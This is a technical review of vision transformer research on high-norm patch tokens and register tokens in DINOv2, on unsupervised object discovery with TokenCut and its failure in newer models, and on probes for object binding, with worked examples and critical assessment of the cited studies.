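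## High-norm patches and register tokens

In some large vision transformers, a few patch tokens have vectors many times longer than the rest. They mostly lie on plain background, such as sky or a blank wall, yet other tokens attend to them heavily. Researchers added register tokens to DINOv2 to get rid of these high-norm patches.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, came across these patches while using DINOv2 with LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch features. LOST had worked well with the original DINO but did poorly with DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the photograph, and the patches at those spots had unusually large norms. A token's norm is the length of its vector:

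$$\lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}$$

In the giant DINOv2 model, ViT-g, most patches had a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, or about six in a grid of 256 patches. The norms formed two separate groups, so the patches above the cutoff are a distinct kind.

### Which models have them

In ViT-g, the high-norm patches separate from the others around layer 15 of 40, and appear only after the first third of training. Darcet and colleagues found them in the large, huge and giant DINOv2 models but not in the tiny, small or base ones. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated many of the experiments and also found none in the small and base models.

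Whether high-norm patches appear depends on more than model size. DINOv2 has none at the base size, but OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III (which is trained on labels) both have them. The original DINO has none, and Darcet and colleagues call it an exception among modern vision transformers. That may overstate how unusual DINO is, since its largest ViT is the same size as DINOv2-B.

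MAE, which is trained to fill in missing pixels, has no high-norm patches even at the large size. Darcet and colleagues suspect this is because its loss applies to individual patches and does not require a summary of the whole image.

### What the patches lose and gain

To see where high-norm patches form, Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer. The patches that later developed high norms were unusually similar to their neighbours. The model loses little information by discarding the contents of such a patch, because the surrounding patches show nearly the same thing.

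They then trained linear probes on single tokens from ViT-g:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact location (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| The patch's own pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet class (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car (accuracy, %) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

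High-norm patches contain less information than other patches about their own location and pixels, but far more about the main object. Since they mostly show background, they must have received the object information through attention. The difference in object information is small on ImageNet, though Baxevanakis and colleagues measured a larger one there for the same model (50.0% against 68.3%).

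Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to "store, process and retrieve" global information. The probes support the claim about storage, since they show that the information is present in these patches. They don't show that the model processes it there or that any later layer retrieves it.

### Registers learned in training

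Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, to the input so that the model would have spare tokens that don't belong to the image. The registers have learned starting values and are discarded at the output. One register was enough to remove the bright spots from DINOv2-L's attention maps. The team settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

The high-norm vectors moved into the registers, and no patch had an unusually large norm. In a model with one register, a probe on that register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the matching model without registers. Ordinary patches kept roughly the same information about location and pixels as before.

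Adding registers slightly improved DINOv2-L's results on classification, segmentation and depth estimation, and made its feature maps smoother. Registers have since become common, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated ViT design, includes four by default.

### The neurons that make a patch long

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the part of the network that produces the high-norm patch vectors. They measured the largest patch norm after every attention and feedforward block, averaged over 1,000 images. In both models they studied, this maximum jumped after one feedforward block, in layer 6 of OpenCLIP's base model and layer 17 of DINOv2-L. The CLS token began to attend heavily to the high-norm patches soon after that block.

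A feedforward block contains several thousand hidden units. Jiang and colleagues call these neurons, so in their work the word doesn't mean an entry in the token's own vector. Each neuron $n$ computes an activation $g_n$ and adds its output vector $w_n$ to the token in proportion:

$$\text{FFN}(\hat{x}_i) = \sum_n g_n(\hat{x}_i)\, w_n$$

Suppose three neurons have output vectors of length 2 that point in the same direction. If each has an activation of 0.5, they add a vector of length 3 to the token. If each has an activation of 50, they add one of length 300, which is far larger than the token's previous vector.

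Similarly, in the real models, fewer than 10 neurons in OpenCLIP and fewer than 25 in DINOv2-L had very high activations on the patch with the highest norm, in the layer where the high-norm vectors appear. Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons. In the examples they plot, the neurons are active at every high-norm patch and almost nowhere else. Several of those in OpenCLIP also have large output weights in the same few dimensions, so their contributions add up.

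To find them automatically, they averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm patches in many images and kept the highest: 10 neurons for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2-L. They then tested whether these neurons cause the long vectors:

1. Choose any patch in the image.
2. For each register neuron, find its highest activation on any token.
3. Give the neuron that activation at the chosen patch, and set it to zero everywhere else.
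4. Run the rest of the network.

The chosen patch's vector became long and the CLS token attended to it, while the original high-norm patches returned to normal length. By choosing several patches, the researchers could arrange the long vectors in the shape of a heart. In OpenCLIP, the same procedure failed with randomly chosen neurons, even when given the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on the register neurons' output vectors, not only on large activations.

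This work may also explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in DINOv2-L that received a lot of attention but didn't have large norms. They measured norms at the end of the network, and Jiang and colleagues found that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer. The patches may therefore have had large norms when the CLS token attended to them, but smaller ones when they were measured.

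### A register without training

The same intervention can move the long vectors out of the image. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, filled with zeros, to a model trained without registers. They then moved the register neurons' activations to that token. They call it a test-time register, because it needs no training. The results for DINOv2-L were:

| | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
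|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Objects located by LOST, PASCAL VOC 2007 (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |

The model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so small differences from it could be due to chance. The LOST difference is far too large to be chance. The first and last columns use the same trained weights and differ mainly in where the high-norm vectors are, so the result is also good causal evidence that high-norm patches account for most of the gap between DINOv2-L with and without registers on this task.

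In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues moved CLIP's long vectors onto misleading words written in photographs. This reduced the rate at which the words fooled CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as covering them with a plain colour (7.6%). A long vector evidently overwrites the information about what its patch shows, as the probes for location and pixels suggested.

### What registers hold

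Darcet and colleagues' aircraft probe shows that a register can contain information about the main object. Jiang and colleagues found the same for ImageNet classes. In DINOv2-L, a probe on one trained register reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the CLS token and 73.3% for a central patch.

The SAE features tell a different story. Fel and colleagues recorded how each feature's activation was distributed over the 261 tokens of DINOv2-B and computed the entropy of that distribution. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. One spread evenly over the four registers has an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.4$, and one spread evenly over all the tokens has $\log 261 \approx 5.6$. This let them pick out hundreds of features that are active only on registers. The examples they show respond to properties of the whole photograph:

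- the style of lighting
- motion blur
- rippling reflections of the kind that water casts
- lens effects, such as wide-angle distortion and a blurred background
- artistic style.

Only one feature was exclusive to the CLS token. It is active in every image and closely tied to the CLS token's position embedding, so it seems to identify the token rather than encode anything about the image.

Despite this contrast, the CLS token can still contain a lot of information, because it can share features with patches. A feature for "dog" that is active on both wouldn't count as exclusive to either. Registers can likewise represent the main object through shared features and the lighting through exclusive ones, so the probe results and the feature counts are compatible. The feature descriptions are less certain, because Fel and colleagues based them on looking at images and didn't test them by, for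 example, blurring a photograph and checking whether the "motion blur" feature responded.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, provide more direct evidence about appearance. They used a linear probe to predict each photograph's average colour from DINOv2-B. Adding the four registers to the average of the patch tokens raised $R^2$ from 0.735 to 0.820. When the probe received every patch separately, adding the registers raised $R^2$ from 0.573 to 0.663. Shuffled registers gave no benefit on average.

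They also trained networks to reconstruct images from the tokens. Reconstructions from the four registers alone had roughly the right colours and textures but lost most of the objects and layout. In another test, they kept a photograph's patch tokens and replaced its registers with those from a recoloured copy. The reconstruction's average colour moved towards that of the copy, but an image classifier's output hardly changed, so the swap mostly affected appearance.

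These results fit Fel and colleagues' account of the register-only features. But colour is much more useful than an abstract category to a network trained to reproduce pixels. A register could encode the category "dog" without enough detail to reconstruct the dog's appearance. The experiments also show how the added decoder uses registers, not how DINOv2 uses them.

For classification, registers seem to duplicate information in other tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the CLS token and the average patch of DINOv2-B and got 85.07% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding all four registers gave 84.92%.

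### The claim that registers hold objects and long patches hold texture

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, instead propose that high-norm patches are a "texture sink", which keeps texture from interfering with the rest of the representation. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on registers and on the highest-norm patches, using layer 8 of DINOv2-S with and without registers. A vision-language model, Gemma 3, then described the patches on which each feature was most active. Its descriptions of register features mostly concerned objects, while those of high-norm patch features concerned texture and background.

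The choice of patches is a serious problem. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms in DINOv2-S, because Darcet and colleagues had found that a separate high-norm group made up 2.37% of patches in ViT-g. But any model has a top 2.37%, whether or not it has a separate group. Neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found such a group in DINOv2-S. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that the 2% of its patches with the highest norms don't tend to lie in redundant regions, unlike the high-norm patches in ViT-g. Their measurements come from the last layer, so a separate group could still exist at layer 8, but Varma and colleagues would need to show that it does.

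The descriptions may also be biased. A patch is a small square of the image, so most background patches show only texture. A register has no patch, and the paper doesn't specify which pictures Gemma saw for the register features. If it saw whole photographs, or patches centred on objects, it would naturally name objects. Varma and colleagues checked the labels by mapping DINOv2's activations into CLIP's space, but such maps can mislabel a property that CLIP doesn't represent.

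#### Removing register features

Varma and colleagues also removed features and measured how much the model's later representations changed. For each token, they set the five most active features to zero and put the SAE's reconstruction in the token's place. They repeated this with the five least active. The cosine similarity to the original representations fell by:

| SAE used | Top five removed (%) | Bottom five removed (%) |
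|---|---|---|
| Registers only | 48.17 | 47.05 |
| Longest patches only | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86 | 7.39 |

They take the first column as evidence that register features are about 150 times as important as the features of high-norm patches. But removing the least active register features did almost as much damage as removing the most active ones. If the damage came from losing what particular features represent, removing the most active ones should have done much more.

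The design of the SAEs makes the comparison even less informative. According to a figure in the paper, each token has exactly six active features. If the "bottom five" come from those six, the two sets share at least four features, and similar results are almost inevitable. If they come from the rest of the dictionary, their activations were already zero and removing them changed nothing, so the whole 47% comes from replacing the registers with reconstructions.

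Those reconstructions are poor, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the original tokens. Stevens and colleagues added the reconstruction error back after editing a feature, but Varma and colleagues describe no such step. They also report no control in which they replaced the registers with reconstructions without removing any features. If this replacement alone lowered similarity by 46%, the top five features would account for only about two percentage points.

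Poor reconstruction doesn't explain the difference between registers and high-norm patches, since both SAEs reconstruct about equally badly. DINOv2-S seems to depend heavily on its registers as a group, and much less on a handful of ordinary background patches.

Another experiment supports a general breakdown. Varma and colleagues replaced the registers one after another with an average value. Replacing one lowered similarity by about 0.01, but replacing a second brought the drop to about 0.50. After the collapse, the same five SAE features were the most active whatever the image showed. They conclude that the collapse doesn't depend on the meaning of the removed features and that registers have a general stabilising role. That conclusion is reasonable, but it means the ablations can't also be evidence that registers hold object-level meaning.

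### Memory, texture store or by-product of attention

The idea that high-norm patches store texture has the least support of the three explanations. The main evidence for it comes from a model that probably has no high-norm patches. It also fits poorly with the results from ViT-g, where a probe on a single high-norm patch can identify a type of car.

The other two explanations both account for why the high-norm patches lie on plain background, where overwriting a patch loses little information. In the memory explanation, other tokens read back information about the particular image from these patches, whereas in the attention explanation, the patches' long vectors mainly give heads a place to put attention weight.

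A head may need a token that can absorb its attention because its attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head responds to dogs and the photograph contains none, so all 256 patches get a score of 0. The head then copies an average of the whole image, which is useless. If one extra token always gets a score of 10, it receives about 99% of the weight ($e^{10} / (e^{10} + 256)$). If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Varma and colleagues attribute an argument of this kind to Jiang and colleagues, whose paper instead traces the long vectors to neurons, though some of its results support the argument.

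Jiang and colleagues first set OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%, so the model does need the long vectors. They then gave every head one additional key $k'$ and value $v'$, which makes the head's output

$$\text{head}(i) = W_O\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j + a_i'\, v'\Big)$$

where $a_i'$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to the new key. For $k'$ and $v'$, they used the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, although no token had a long vector any more.

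Because $k'$ and $v'$ are the same for every photograph, they can't store information about any particular one. OpenCLIP's performance on this task therefore depends on the long vectors' constant effect on attention, not on information stored in them. Consistent with this, Darcet and colleagues observed that high-norm patches in OpenCLIP stand out in the queries and keys but not in the values, so heads can attend to them while copying little of what makes them long.

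The probes still show that these tokens contain information about the image. Like any other token, a high-norm patch receives information from the rest of the image in later layers. It keeps few details of its own, so it may end up containing mostly a summary of the image. This summary could be a side effect that no other token uses.

The evidence for DINOv2 is less complete, because Jiang and colleagues report the constant key and value only for OpenCLIP. For DINOv2-L, they measured what registers add to the other tokens in the last attention layer. One test-time register had nearly the same effect as five (cosine similarity 0.985), as expected if it only holds large activations. But when they merged the four trained registers into a single token, the similarity was only 0.834. Trained registers may therefore do something more, such as passing on information about lighting or blur.

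The collapse in DINOv2-S is also hard to explain if registers only have a constant effect, since replacing them with averages should then do little harm. The average may not be a state the network can use. Darcet and colleagues noticed that register norms cluster around a few distinct values, and an average could fall between them.

Neither account explains why DINOv2-B lacks high-norm patches, even though it has the same image-level loss and the same kind of attention heads as DINOv2-L. Yet when DINOv2-B has registers, it develops hundreds of features that appear nowhere else. Those features can't simply be what high-norm patches used to hold, because DINOv2-B without registers had no such patches.

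## How patches of one object are grouped

Suppose a photograph shows two identical sheep standing apart on a lawn. The claim that DINOv2 "finds" the sheep could mean any of three things:

- Attention outlines objects. The CLS token reads mainly from the sheep and little from the grass.
- An object's patches have similar features. The vector of a woolly patch is closer to those of other woolly patches than to those of grass.
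- The model encodes individual things. The vectors contain information that a head and a leg belong to the same sheep, and that another leg belongs to the other sheep.

Object emergence is the ability to separate an object's patches from the rest by attention or feature similarity alone, without a trained head. A model could separate two sheep from the background this way even if it gave both sheep exactly the same features. Researchers call the further ability to tell the two sheep apart object binding.

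### Finding an object by cutting a graph

DINO's attention maps made object emergence well known, but the similarities between its patches locate objects more accurately. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, introduced a method called TokenCut, which works as follows:

1. Take the last layer's key vector for every patch.
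2. Link every pair of patches. The link has a weight of 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise.
3. Divide the patches into two groups with weak links between them.
4. Choose one group as the object, keep its largest connected region and draw a box around it.

For groups $A$ and $B$, step 3 minimises the normalised cut:

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}$$

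Here $C(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between the groups, and $C(A,V)$ is the total weight of the links from $A$ to all patches, including its own.

Suppose an image has two sheep patches and four grass patches. Each patch is linked to itself and to every other patch of its kind, and one sheep patch also has a stray link to one grass patch. Separating sheep from grass breaks one link, but so does cutting off the sheep patch that has no stray link, so counting broken links alone can't distinguish the two divisions. The normalised cut also penalises groups with few links, so it is lower for the correct division (1/5 + 1/17 = 0.26) than for the single patch (1/2 + 1/20 = 0.55).

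Checking every possible division would take far too long, so TokenCut solves an approximate version. With $E$ for the matrix of link weights and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of each patch's total, it solves

$$(D - E)\,y = \lambda D\,y$$

and uses the solution with the second-smallest $\lambda$. (The smallest gives every patch the same value.) This assigns one number to each patch, and TokenCut splits the patches at the average. It takes the group containing the largest absolute value as the object, on the assumption that objects have fewer links than the background. A close-up of a sheep with a little grass in one corner could violate that assumption.

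The usual score is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the predicted box and a true object's box have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Wang and colleagues report 45.8% for boxes drawn from attention maps, 61.9% for LOST and 68.8% for TokenCut, all with the small DINO model on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs (VOC07).

CorLoc is a lenient metric. A photograph of ten objects counts as correct if the predicted box matches one of them, and a box around the whole image counts as correct if an object's box fills half of it. The score also doesn't measure whether the model distinguishes two objects of the same kind.

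### Why newer models do worse

Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, ran TokenCut on the small, base and large versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. On VOC07, DINO scores about 69%, but all six newer models score between 39% and 48%, even though they do better at segmentation with a trained head.

The result depends partly on which vectors TokenCut uses. Siméoni and colleagues ran it on the output patch features instead of the keys and got 66.1% for the largest DINOv3, compared with 60.1% for DINO-B and 55.6% for the giant DINOv2. Lin and colleagues also used output features but got only 48.6% for the large DINOv3, a smaller model. Model size may therefore matter, though the two teams may also have used different image sizes or thresholds.

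High-norm patches explain only part of the gap between DINOv2 and DINO. When Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on VOC07, DINOv2 scored 55.4% even with registers, compared with 61.9% for DINO. Lin and colleagues found that registers improved TokenCut results far more for the large DINOv2 than for the base model, which has no high-norm patches.

### A pattern on white noise

Lin and colleagues looked for another cause by giving the models white noise, in which every pixel is independent of the others. Patches don't overlap, so neighbouring patches contain unrelated noise, and any smooth pattern across the grid of features must come from the model.

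They collected the final keys for one noise image of 448 by 448 pixels, subtracted their mean and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the keys varied most. Each direction gives one number $c_a$ for each patch $a$, which they placed on the grid as a map. To test whether the map was spatially coherent, they computed Moran's $I$:

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^2}$$

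where $N$ is the number of patches, $w_{ab}$ is 1 for patches that share an edge and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all $w_{ab}$. On a 4 by 4 grid, a map with 1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half scores 0.67. A checkerboard scores −1, and a random map scores close to 0.

They then rescaled $I$ so that the threshold depends on the size of the grid:

$$z = \sqrt{N}\left(I + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

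They kept directions in order of decreasing variance, stopping at the first with a $z$ below 3. On DINOv2-B's grid of 1,024 patches, a direction reaches this threshold when $I$ is above about 0.09, so weak coherence is enough.

DINOv2-B had 62 such directions and DINOv3-B had 13. DINOv3-B's maps were smooth waves across the image, DINOv2-B's combined gradients with patterns aligned to the grid, and DINO-B's were faint gradients. Lin and colleagues call this "pareidolia", after people's tendency to see faces in random shapes. They call the space spanned by these noise directions the pareidolic subspace.

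On photographs, the noise directions make up 8% of all directions in DINOv2-B but hold 53% of the variance between patches. In DINOv3-B, 2% of the directions hold 65%. The same percentages apply to the squared distances between patches, so most of the difference between two patches' representations lies in these directions.

However, the 53% measures everything DINOv2-B represents along these directions, which may include more than the pattern it produces on noise. For example, a direction that forms a smooth wave on noise could also separate sheep from grass in a photograph.

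#### Does the same pattern return?

A model could produce a different smooth pattern for each noise image. To check, Lin and colleagues used eight noise images, with $R_i$ for the keys of image $i$ after subtracting their mean. They averaged the first four and the last four separately and compared the two averages:

$$\kappa = \frac{\left\langle \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4} R_i,\ \tfrac14\sum_{i=5}^{8} R_i \right\rangle}{\tfrac18\sum_{i=1}^{8} \lVert R_i\rVert^2}$$

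The index $\kappa$ estimates how much of the response is the same every time. For example, $\kappa$ would be about 0.75 if three quarters of each response's squared size came from a fixed pattern and the rest from unrelated variation. Its value is about 0.75 for DINOv2-B, 0.96 for DINOv3-B and 0.20 for DINO-B.

A fixed pattern can determine what TokenCut finds. On 50 new noise images, DINOv2-B produced the same box in the top left 46 times, and DINOv3-B produced the same box all 50 times. In 34–58% of VOC07 photographs, the newer models produced a box that ran along two borders of the image, covered at least 40% of it and missed the object.

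### Shrinking the noise directions

If these directions obscure the objects, shrinking them should help. Lin and colleagues measured the variance $\lambda_j$ of each noise direction on the noise image and compared it with the median variance $m$ of the other directions. They then multiplied every patch's coordinate along direction $j$ by

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{m/\lambda_j}$$

and left the rest of the vector unchanged. A direction with 100 times the median variance would shrink to a tenth of its size.

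Suppose each key has two numbers, the first for a left-to-right pattern and the second for content. A sheep patch on the left is (5, 1), a sheep patch on the right is (−5, 1), and a grass patch on the left is (5, −1). The left sheep patch has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the grass patch and −0.92 to the other sheep patch, so the method groups patches by side. If the first number is reduced to a tenth of its size, the similarities become −0.6 to the grass patch and 0.6 to the other sheep patch, so the method groups patches by content.

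The table compares this correction with two others on VOC07. RASA removes the directions from which a linear model can predict a patch's row and column.

| Model | Original keys | With trained registers | RASA | Noise directions shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 40.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 63.4 |
| DINOv2-B | 47.7 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 65.4 |
| DINOv2-L | 46.4 | 58.9 | 49.2 | 65.5 |
| DINOv3-S | 39.6 | built in | 45.3 | 65.4 |
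| DINOv3-B | 42.5 | built in | 56.0 | 68.1 |
| DINOv3-L | 39.9 | built in | 52.6 | 63.2 |

The correction uses no labels and closes most of the gap to DINO, so the information about objects must already have been in the keys. Shrinking the same number of random directions lowered DINOv2-B's score to 39.9% and left DINOv3-B's at 42.6%, so the choice of directions matters. Removing the directions with the most variance on photographs also lowered DINOv2-B's score, to 30.1%, but raised DINOv3-B's to 59.1%. In DINOv3-B, these directions may therefore be mostly noise directions.

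Lin and colleagues appear to have chosen a TokenCut threshold using VOC07, but the gains were as large on two datasets they didn't use to choose it. The correction also helped find moving objects in video, raising DINOv3-L's score from 18.6% to 78.5% on one dataset. The gains were smaller when TokenCut used the output features, with DINOv2-B rising from 42.1% to 52.1%. The noise directions may be less of a problem in the outputs, or something else may limit the score.

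The score for boxes drawn from DINOv2-B's CLS attention also rose after the correction, from 14.4% to 48.8%. Nozawa and colleagues found that DINOv2's attention follows objects fairly well, which is compatible with the low starting score because they studied the large model and measured overlap patch by patch. A few high-attention patches in the background can ruin a box while barely changing the overlap.

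In DINOv3-B, the noise directions are mainly in some heads. In the last layer, they account for 68–85% of the squared size of the keys in five heads, but only 36–46% in the other seven. Using just the least affected head, TokenCut scored 71.5% on photographs held out from the analysis, slightly better than it did with the corrected keys of all heads. Using a single head didn't work in DINOv2-B, where every head is affected.

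*Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) also selects heads that represent objects, but from every layer. On VOC07, it reports gains over TokenCut of 9.5 points for DINOv2 and 4.8 for DINOv3. Lin and colleagues tested the method on their six models and found changes from −5.0 to +6.0 points, so its benefit seems to depend on the model or the settings.

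Object grouping can also be hidden in models trained with labels. *Spec²R* (2026) presents a correction that raises TokenCut's score on VOC07 by 14.45 points for DeiT-III and by 29.85 for FlexiViT, another ViT trained with labels. None of the corrected models scores higher than DINO.

### Is the pattern just the position code?

A pattern that is the same for every noise image can depend only on a patch's location, so it is by definition a kind of position code. Lin and colleagues averaged over noise images to get it, whereas *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* computes a very similar position part by averaging over photographs.

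But the problem seems to involve more than row and column coordinates. RASA, which removes the directions that predict row and column, recovers only 1.9 points for DINOv2-B, while the full correction recovers 17.7. For DINOv3-B, RASA recovers 13.5 of 25.6 points, so coordinates may explain much more of the problem in that model.

The comparison doesn't rule out a more complex position code. For example, a direction could have high values at the left and right edges of the image and low values in the centre. Those values would depend entirely on location, but a linear prediction of a patch's column from them would fail, so RASA might not remove the direction. It might also leave in place directions whose values rise and fall in waves across the grid.

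Lin and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be able to recover a patch's position even when position has little effect on the similarity between patches. Doubling the component of each patch's representation along a position direction leaves the same information available to the probe but makes patches at different locations less similar.

They also added DINOv3-B's noise pattern to DINO-B's keys. As the pattern's share of the variance approached its share in DINOv3-B, DINO-B's score fell to DINOv3-B's level. This is good causal evidence that the pattern can prevent TokenCut from finding objects. The pattern lowered the score just as much when its values were shuffled among the patches, so large variation across patches that is unrelated to the objects is enough to cause the failure, even without the pattern's smooth shape.

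One could test the position explanation directly by computing the average key at each location over thousands of photographs and subtracting it before running TokenCut. If this restored the scores as much as shrinking the noise directions did, a fixed position code would explain the problem. If it helped much less, the directions must also contain variation that depends on the image.

### Why the pattern survives to the last layer

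Lin and colleagues measured $\kappa$ in every layer and found that the pattern is strong in the early and middle layers of all four model families they traced. In DINO, $\kappa$ falls to 0.22 by the last layer, but it is still 0.68 in iBOT, 0.76 in DINOv2 and 0.95 in DINOv3. iBOT differs from DINO mainly by adding a patch-level loss.

The same division appeared among 24 models. Final values ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 for models trained with only an image-level loss, and from 0.48 to 0.96 for those trained with a patch-level loss. The patch-level group included MAE, which predicts pixels, so the effect isn't specific to DINO's method.

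Two small ViTs, one with the patch-level loss and one without, were trained on 100 ImageNet classes with the same data order, schedule and random seed. Adding the loss kept the pattern strong and lowered object discovery by 5.6 points, although it raised nearest-neighbour classification from 66.3% to 69.7%. The released small iBOT was also trained further with and without its patch-level loss, and the version that kept the loss ended 8.4 points lower on object discovery.

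These experiments are strong evidence that the patch-level loss keeps the pattern in the last layer, at least in small models. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model learns what is likely to appear at each location by predicting hidden patches, and that noise reveals these learned predictions.

A simpler explanation is that the model must preserve location information to predict different features for different hidden patches. The student receives the same mask token at every hidden patch, so only the position embedding distinguishes these patches at the input. The two explanations are hard to separate because the model's prediction for a patch depends on where the patch is.

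Neither explanation applies directly to DINOv2-B, because Oquab and colleagues distilled it from ViT-g without masking. DINOv2-B may have learned the pattern by copying the features of ViT-g, which also has a fairly high $\kappa$ of 0.65.

### Where semantic structure comes from

A patch-level loss can make objects less distinct within an image while making their parts easier to match between images. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) studied this matching by training large ViTs on ImageNet with different parts of DINOv2's method. For a point on one animal, such as its left ear, they found the most similar patch on another animal of the same kind and checked whether it was close enough to the corresponding point.

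| Loss and views used in training | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, ImageNet (%) | Correct matches between objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses, 2 large and 8 small crops | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| Image-level loss, 2 large and 8 small crops | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| Image-level loss, 2 large crops | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| Image-level loss, 1 large and 8 small crops | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| Image-level loss, 1 large crop with 4 colour changes | 22.4 | 20.1 |
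| Image-level loss, crops from different images of one class | 31.0 | 7.3 |
| Patch-level loss only | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Training with only two large crops of each image and the image-level loss produced most of the matching ability. Removing the small crops hurt classification but barely changed matching. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that semantic structure comes mainly from making the model's outputs agree between two large views of the same image, and that the patch-level loss refines it.

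The patch-level loss adds 10.5 points, so "refines" may understate its role. But it can't produce the structure alone, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results with iBOT.

Sunagad and colleagues also conclude that the important signal is the difference in position between the two crops. When both views showed the same crop with different colours, matching fell from 31.2% to 20.1%. The model trained with one large and eight small crops did even worse, although its views differed in position. Small crops often show only part of an object, so the views probably also need to show enough of the same object.

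When both crops covered a fixed share of the image, classification was best at 40% and matching at 60%. Across the experiments, matching also predicted performance on tasks such as segmentation better than classification did. Choosing a training method by ImageNet accuracy may therefore lead to worse patch features.

The findings about the patch-level loss are compatible because matching depends on which patch in another image is most similar, while TokenCut depends on whether the patches in one image form two groups. The teams also used different vectors and models, so running both tests on the same models would show whether the loss involves a trade-off.

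### Which patches belong to the same thing

A model that groups wool apart from grass may still not distinguish one sheep from another. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe that receives the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and predicts whether they belong to the same object:

$$p(\text{same}) = \sigma\left(x^{\top} W y + b\right)$$

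where $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability. The probe multiplies numbers from the two vectors because an ordinary weighted sum can't detect sameness. Suppose one number is 1 on the left sheep and −1 on the right sheep. The sums for two patches are 2 or −2 within a sheep and 0 between sheep, so no single threshold separates the cases. The products are 1 within a sheep and −1 between sheep.

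Li and colleagues trained probes on ADE20K, using the outlines of individual objects. Always answering "different" gives 72.6% accuracy. The best layer of each model gave:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 86.7 |
| DINOv2-B | 87.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 90.2 |
| DINOv2-g | 88.8 |
| Large ViT trained on labels | 84.2 |
| Large CLIP | 82.9 |
| Large MAE | 76.3 |

For DINOv2-L, the probe beat simpler measures, including cosine similarity and the next layer's query-key match. It also beat a method that predicted each patch's class and compared the classes, so the features seem to contain more information than the object's class.

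#### Identical cars

Another test used a constructed image of two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. In DINOv2-L's middle layers, the probe could tell the identical cars apart, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object.

Two identical patches differ only in their position embeddings and, as a result, in the information they receive from other patches. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the model uses location information to separate identical objects and later discards that information. A probe for exact coordinates also became less accurate near the end of the network.

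Across many images, Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the probe at middle depth was 13.5 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The gap shrank to 4.0 points by DINOv2-L's last layer, whereas Li and colleagues' account predicts that it would grow. The car result comes from a single constructed image, so the shift towards grouping by class may not be general.

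#### How far the signal reaches

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can get high accuracy partly by linking nearby patches. Singal measured how the predicted probability changes with the distance $d$ between two patches of one object and described it as

$$p(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

On COCO photographs, DINOv3-L's same-object probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. In ADE20K, the share of same-object pairs that the probe classified correctly fell from 97.5% for objects of 2–4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. The features may therefore link an animal's ear to its head much more reliably than to a distant hoof.

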